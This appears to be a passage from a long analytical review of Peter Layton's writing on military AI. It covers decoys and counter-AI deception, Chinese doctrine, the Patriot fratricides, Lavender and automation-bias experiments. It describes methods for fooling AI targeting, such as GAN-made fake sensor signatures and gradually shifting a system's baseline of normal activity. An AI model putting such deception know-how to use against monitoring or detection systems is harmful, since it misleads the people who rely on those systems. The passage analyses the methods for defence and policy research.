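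Any success may also be brief. AI experts told Chapple that a vivid pattern won't work for long. Developers can collect pictures of striped trucks or tyre-covered bombers and retrain their models on them, though Xataka On's *Russia has been camouflaging some of its fighters and bombers with tires* points out that the deceiving side can then switch to some other object. The advantage goes to whichever side changes faster, and a soldier can repaint a truck in an afternoon.

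### Chinese training against AI

China's army practises this kind of deception, which it calls "counter-AI warfare". Singer and Graham describe a night exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert. The Blue side, using AI-assisted targeting, appeared to wipe out Red's artillery, but Red had filled the range with decoy guns and devices that imitated the signatures of troops and units. Blue revealed its own guns by firing at them, and when the controllers stopped the exercise, Blue had lost more than half of its firing units.

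This was deception in the full sense, because Blue believed it had won and acted on that belief. The case is limited as evidence about AI, since the explanation comes from the winning commander and Blue's officers may have been as easy to fool as their software. But it does show that a decoy can make the enemy reveal its own position, a benefit that Layton's discussion of wasted missiles leaves out.

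Chinese doctrine goes beyond decoys. An article in the army's newspaper in May 2025 advised attacking an enemy's data, algorithms and computing power all at once. Attacks on data include coatings and transmitters that make one vehicle resemble another, down to the vibration of its engine. Deception would need to be this thorough to work against the many sensors on the battlefield Layton describes. Attacks on algorithms use inputs designed to make the software search fruitlessly. Attacks on computing power range from missile strikes on data centres to floods of electronic noise that keep the processors busy. Layton's plan to strike the enemy's fusion facility would fit this last category.

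The Chinese military also trains to see through deception. In August 2023, a Chinese drone regiment added fake targets to its exercises so that pilots had to tell them from real ones. In a 2024 study, Chinese researchers worked on underwater drones that could recognise and ignore acoustic decoys while attacking a ship.

### Does AI favour the hider or the finder?

Layton leaves open whether AI will help those who hide more than those who search. RAND researchers Geist and Blumenthal (2019) argue in *Military Deception* that it will, for two main reasons.

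The first is access to data. A force can record its own ships, vehicles and radio traffic in detail and use the recordings to train software that produces convincing fakes. The searcher has to learn from whatever the enemy reveals. Geist and Blumenthal point to generative adversarial networks, in which one program makes fakes, another tries to spot them, and each improves by competing with the other. The method became famous for producing photographs of people who don't exist, and Geist and Blumenthal think it could produce false sensor signatures too. A hider could also add signs of forgery to its genuine signals, so that the enemy's detection software rejects them as fakes.

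Geist and Blumenthal's other reason is that data fusion software has to use approximations, because tracking many targets at once is so complex. These approximations sometimes give wrong answers even when the data is good. In 2019 such systems worked fairly well in quiet conditions, but their performance deteriorated quickly in clutter. The two researchers imagine "fog of war machines" that plan decoys and false signals to exploit these errors.

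The argument that the finder has the advantage rests on the number of sensors. Ryan and Singer cite the rule, named after the British Second World War scientific adviser R. V. Jones, that deception gets harder as the victim gains more channels of information. Those channels now include commercial satellites and NASA's public fire-detection service, which analysts use to estimate artillery fire in Ukraine. But under the same rule, the victim believes the deception more readily when the deceiver controls more of those channels.

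Learning may help the finder as well. In a 2020 article in the Australian military journal The Forge, Jacob Simpson proposed ways to corrupt an enemy's AI. He expected such a system to be weakest at the start of a war, when it has trained mostly on simulations, and conceded that the deceiver's advantage would not last. He also described how an enemy could exploit a system that keeps updating its baseline for normal activity, by increasing flights a little at a time until preparations for an attack look routine. Simpson thought one successful deception might make commanders stop trusting their AI, which would give the deceiver some benefit even after the trick stopped working.

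Models have become much better since both articles, which probably helps the finder most with decoys that contain a visible mistake. The bloggers who noticed the wooden interceptors needed good judgement and time. A capable model at a headquarters could make the same checks on every video before anyone fires. But a commander could not use it to recover detail that a cheap drone's camera never captured, or to learn why an army has gathered in Sumy. The hider can also use better models to test decoys before the enemy sees them. Geist and Blumenthal's claim is therefore still open, but the Patriot decoys suggest that the finder's trouble often starts with poor pictures. Improving those requires better sensors and a way to get them close enough to the target.

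### The island chain

Layton's 2024 forecast of a no man's land along the first island chain, between China and a US-led coalition, assumes that forces will be good at finding their enemies. He infers that the balance now favours defence, which suits Taiwan, Japan, Australia and other countries content with existing borders. But he also warns that a country that seizes territory quickly would then have the defender's advantage and be hard to push out.

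Ukraine supports this forecast only in part. Its deadly zone depends on large numbers of cheap drones over a narrow strip of land, where attackers can check a target repeatedly and hitting a few fakes matters little. At sea, the targets are fewer and much larger, but attackers must search far more space and have fewer, more expensive missiles. Good decoys are most effective in these conditions. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, a study of Chinese military procurement by a Georgetown University research centre, found that China's military was interested in AI for sensing at sea and in space, and advised Washington to invest in deception and counter-sensing in response.

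Geist and Blumenthal predict a different outcome from Layton's if those investments succeed. They expect better deception to help attackers in some circumstances and defenders in others, and to leave governments unable to tell which side has the advantage. China might then be deterred from crossing a strait it could have crossed, or attempt a crossing because it wrongly believed its decoys would work.

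## What does Layton leave to humans, and can they do it?

Layton wants people and AI to work as a human–machine team, in which each makes up for the other's weaknesses. His 2021 argument for this is mostly practical. He writes that nobody understands well enough how AI fails, and that theory gives little help in predicting when a particular system will go wrong, so people have to keep checking its output. He also thinks people are better than AI at generalising from limited information and at judging uncertain situations.

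As evidence that human-machine teams work, Layton quotes Garry Kasparov's 2010 account of a chess tournament in which people working with computers beat the strongest computers playing alone. Chess programs have improved enormously since then, and chess players, unlike soldiers, can be sure that the pieces they see are real.

### Who decides what

Layton describes three control modes. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot take certain actions, such as firing, until a person approves them. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person monitors it and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves or supervises what the machine does. The first two modes can differ only in what happens when nobody responds. After announcing that it is about to fire, a machine with a human in the loop waits for permission, while one with a human on the loop fires unless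 someone objects.

In theory, Layton's "sense–predict–agree–act" cycle keeps a human in the loop, because the software acts only after a person agrees. But he doesn't describe what happens if the person disagrees, or what they would base their disagreement on.

Layton divides the work more specifically in air defence. People work out the overall strategy, choose and rank the targets, and approve each engagement. The software flies the uncrewed fighters and handles the dogfighting, a task at which an AI had just beaten an experienced F-16 pilot in a DARPA simulation. But Layton isn't consistent about who ranks the targets. Earlier in the same chapter, as in his land concept, the software ranks them and the commander only approves the list.

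He does not ask for a human in the loop everywhere:

| Task | Control that Layton expects |
|---|---|
| Defending a ship against missiles | On the loop, then out of the loop as more missiles (or more hypersonic ones) arrive |
| Firing missiles from a large uncrewed ship | In or on the loop, from another ship or from shore |
| Air defence, and long-range strikes on land | In or on the loop, as the force prefers |
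| Unarmed reconnaissance drones over enemy territory | Largely autonomous, with people changing the route or task when needed |
| Armed drones attacking deep in enemy territory | Doubtful in any mode |

The last row follows from the AI's need for human help and the difficulty of providing it during jamming. A drone sent to attack air defences needs to know where the radars and missile batteries are, but the enemy keeps moving them and changing their signals. Some of these changes will confuse the AI, and a person will have to sort them out. That person would need a fast, unbroken long-distance link, and Layton thinks it would be imprudent to rely on one while the enemy is jamming. He would rather have a few crewed aircraft attack, surrounded by many drones that find and fool the enemy. A drone close to a crewed aircraft might still fire at a target the crew had approved.

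The drawback is that aircrew have to fly into the defences. Armed forces may not continue to accept this danger. Ukraine's use of drones that recognise their own targets shows that some already accept the risk of a machine making a mistake, at least near the front line.

Layton also expects each person to supervise more machines. In 2020, the US Army needed two people to operate one robotic combat vehicle by remote control. He reports that one person should be able to control 12 by 2035.

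### Phalanx and Patriot

Layton's two warnings from combat both involve older, rule-based weapons. One is Phalanx, the ship's gun that fired at a cloud of chaff. Later, in January 2024, the American destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx to shoot down a Houthi cruise missile in the Red Sea. Neither incident is much evidence of how reliable the gun is.

Patriot is more instructive. Layton records that it has shot down fast ballistic missiles but also two friendly aircraft. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist who had worked with Patriot since the late 1970s, explains how Patriot came to shoot down the aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The Army had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles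 at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where there is much more in the air to mistake for a missile.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado, which the software classified as a radar-homing missile. The rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence, and they did. Commanders then kept the launchers on standby as a precaution, so that someone could take a second look before any launch.

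Some time later, radar interference produced a track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor used its own seeker to look for the missile and found a US Navy F-18 instead.

So the step meant to give people more control set off the second accident. The officer had full authority over the launchers but either did not know or had forgotten what the order would do in that mode.

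Hawley had warned of such problems in a 1992 paper. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army trusted the automatic mode more while giving its crews less training and experience. He argues that people are very poor at watching a machine that nearly always works. A general described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In Hawley's view, an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever its official label.

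Stricter control also had a drawback. After the F-18 was lost, the US Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Crews often have no time to ask when a ballistic missile is on its way, so Hawley thinks the rule took Patriot out of combat. He still favours a high level of automation against large salvos, because people approving shots one at a time could not keep up. His view supports Layton's plan for ships.

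Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, traces some of the causes of the Patriot shootdowns and other accidents to the way armed forces buy and develop software. One case is the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John McCain and an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the navigation software. An operator can't redesign a confusing control system in a moment of panic, so putting a person in the loop does little to fix this kind of fault.

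### Lavender and GIS Arta

In his 2024 article for The Strategist, Layton discusses Lavender, an Israeli system that apparently identified 37,000 people as linked to Hamas early in the Gaza war. Analysts had to approve its recommendations before an attack, but often reviewed each one for only 20 seconds. Layton sees two biases at work: automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and action bias, a preference for doing something over waiting.

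He adds that Lavender affected strategy as well as individual decisions. The military had used it to build up long-term intelligence and then switched it to producing targets quickly. Foot soldiers were easier to find than senior commanders, so they made up most of the people attacked.

These figures come from an April 2024 investigation by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, which relied on six unnamed intelligence officers. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said its analysts had to examine each target independently.

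In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) also doubt part of the story. Citing a later Washington Post report, they think the account of reviews lasting seconds was probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence commanders had chosen to require. If so, automation bias doesn't explain what happened, because an analyst who correctly applies a loose standard is following orders, and more vigilance wouldn't change the result.

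If the reviews really were that short, the technology was not the reason. Reviewing all 37,000 names for 20 minutes each would take about 12,300 hours, or roughly a month for 50 analysts working eight-hour days. A ship's captain facing a salvo of missiles, by contrast, cannot take longer to decide.

Layton contrasts Lavender with GIS Arta, a Ukrainian system nicknamed "Uber for artillery". He says GIS Arta gives users a combined picture of the battlefield and leaves them to decide what to attack based on what they know of the situation. The contrast may be less sharp than he suggests, since Kahn and colleagues list GIS Arta among systems that provide algorithmic recommendations.

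It also counts against Layton's own earlier design, because the ranked target lists in his land and air concepts are closer to Lavender than to GIS Arta, as he describes them.

### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment in 2022 on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each person had a few seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An adviser, described as either an AI or a human analyst, then gave an opinion that was right or wrong at random, and the person could change their answer. People who knew a little about AI were the most inclined to trust it too much, while those who knew more were better at judging when to rely on it.

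Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier study. Across the easier rounds with AI advice, whether that advice was right or wrong, the cadets followed the AI in switching to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and the public 9.0 per cent. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task.

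This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that military training made the difference, as the researchers acknowledge. The cadets knew more about AI to begin with, and they took the test three years later, after chatbots had become familiar.

The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of these rounds. That figure is probably misleading, because it seems to include people whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to change it. With 702 people, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 1,560 such rounds in total, and the team counted 1,592.

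Rejecting good advice can be dangerous. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly and the crew overrode it.

Other experiments have produced much worse results than the one at West Point. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to tell enemy fighters from civilians in ambiguous images. When a robot adviser disagreed at random, people usually reversed their decisions. By contrast, in *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of military ethical decisions, no participant reported following a robot's advice blindly, and several said they did not trust a computer's morals. But people may not notice when they rely too much on a machine, so their own reports are weak evidence.

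### A second look at the same picture

The West Point result covers only rounds in which people could check the AI's advice themselves, because they had the aircraft and a guide to its features in front of them. The researchers left out the harder rounds, in which one feature was hidden, because nobody could have verified the answer.

A commander looking at Layton's fused picture of the battlefield is often in the same position as someone in a harder round, because looking at the screen again won't expose a decoy that has already fooled the software.

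In the earlier example of one warship and four good decoys, only 27 per cent of the flagged contacts were real (0.9 ships to 2.4 decoys). A reviewer who sees only what the AI sees, and approves everything, leaves that share unchanged. Suppose instead that the reviewer has separate information, such as a report from a submarine, and uses it to reject 70 per cent of the decoys while approving 90 per cent of the real ships. That leaves 0.81 real ships and 0.72 decoys, so the share rises to 53 per cent. Like a second sensor of a different type, the reviewer helps by adding information the AI lacks, but needs enough time to use it.

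Knowing that a system is reliable doesn't solve the problem. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the public made almost no distinction. Relying more on a tested system is sensible when its mistakes are accidental, but an enemy who has found a trick that works can make even that system give wrong answers with high confidence.

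Better AI may make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more errors of this kind with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. As the software improves, it will make fewer mistakes, but people will be less ready for them, and an enemy will be trying to cause them.

### What design and training can do

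Armed forces can do something about this. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* considers remedies involving users, technical design and the organisation. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that the most effective interfaces make people question the machine's answer and check it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding may increase misplaced trust. In Layton's system, a good interface might show the commander which sensors support a contact and which have detected nothing. A decoy that looks right but makes no sound would then stand out, unless the fusion software had already hidden the disagreement between the sensors.

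Layton draws a similar lesson from Lavender. He argues that designers should build the AI around its users' task, and that forces should not simply switch it from one function to another.

Hawley recommends training crews hands-on with difficult cases so they learn from experience when to trust the system and when to question it. After 2003 the Army added incidents like the two shootdowns to its courses and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But by 2017 it had not lengthened the training much, and it still moved people on before they became experts. Similar mistakes kept occurring in tests, especially when events departed from the script. An enemy using deception will try to create situations that crews have not rehearsed, so crews would probably learn more from exercises against people trying to fool them than from scripted drills.

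### The rules on human control

Neither American nor Australian rules require a person to approve every shot. The main American policy, the 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Australia relies on the general law of armed conflict, which requires it to review whether new weapons are lawful but does not prescribe how people must control them. Both countries support a non-binding declaration on military AI that calls for training to reduce automation bias, and a May 2025 draft from United Nations talks on autonomous weapons includes a similar measure.

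The effect of such wording depends on how armed forces interpret it. Hawley writes that air defence units had worked for about 20 years under a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody had clearly defined, and that officials treated it as met if somebody was sitting at the console.

The American directive waives a special review by senior officials for supervised weapons that defend crewed ships against sudden or very large attacks. Layton expects navies to take the human out of the loop when the salvo grows, and doing so would fall outside that exemption.
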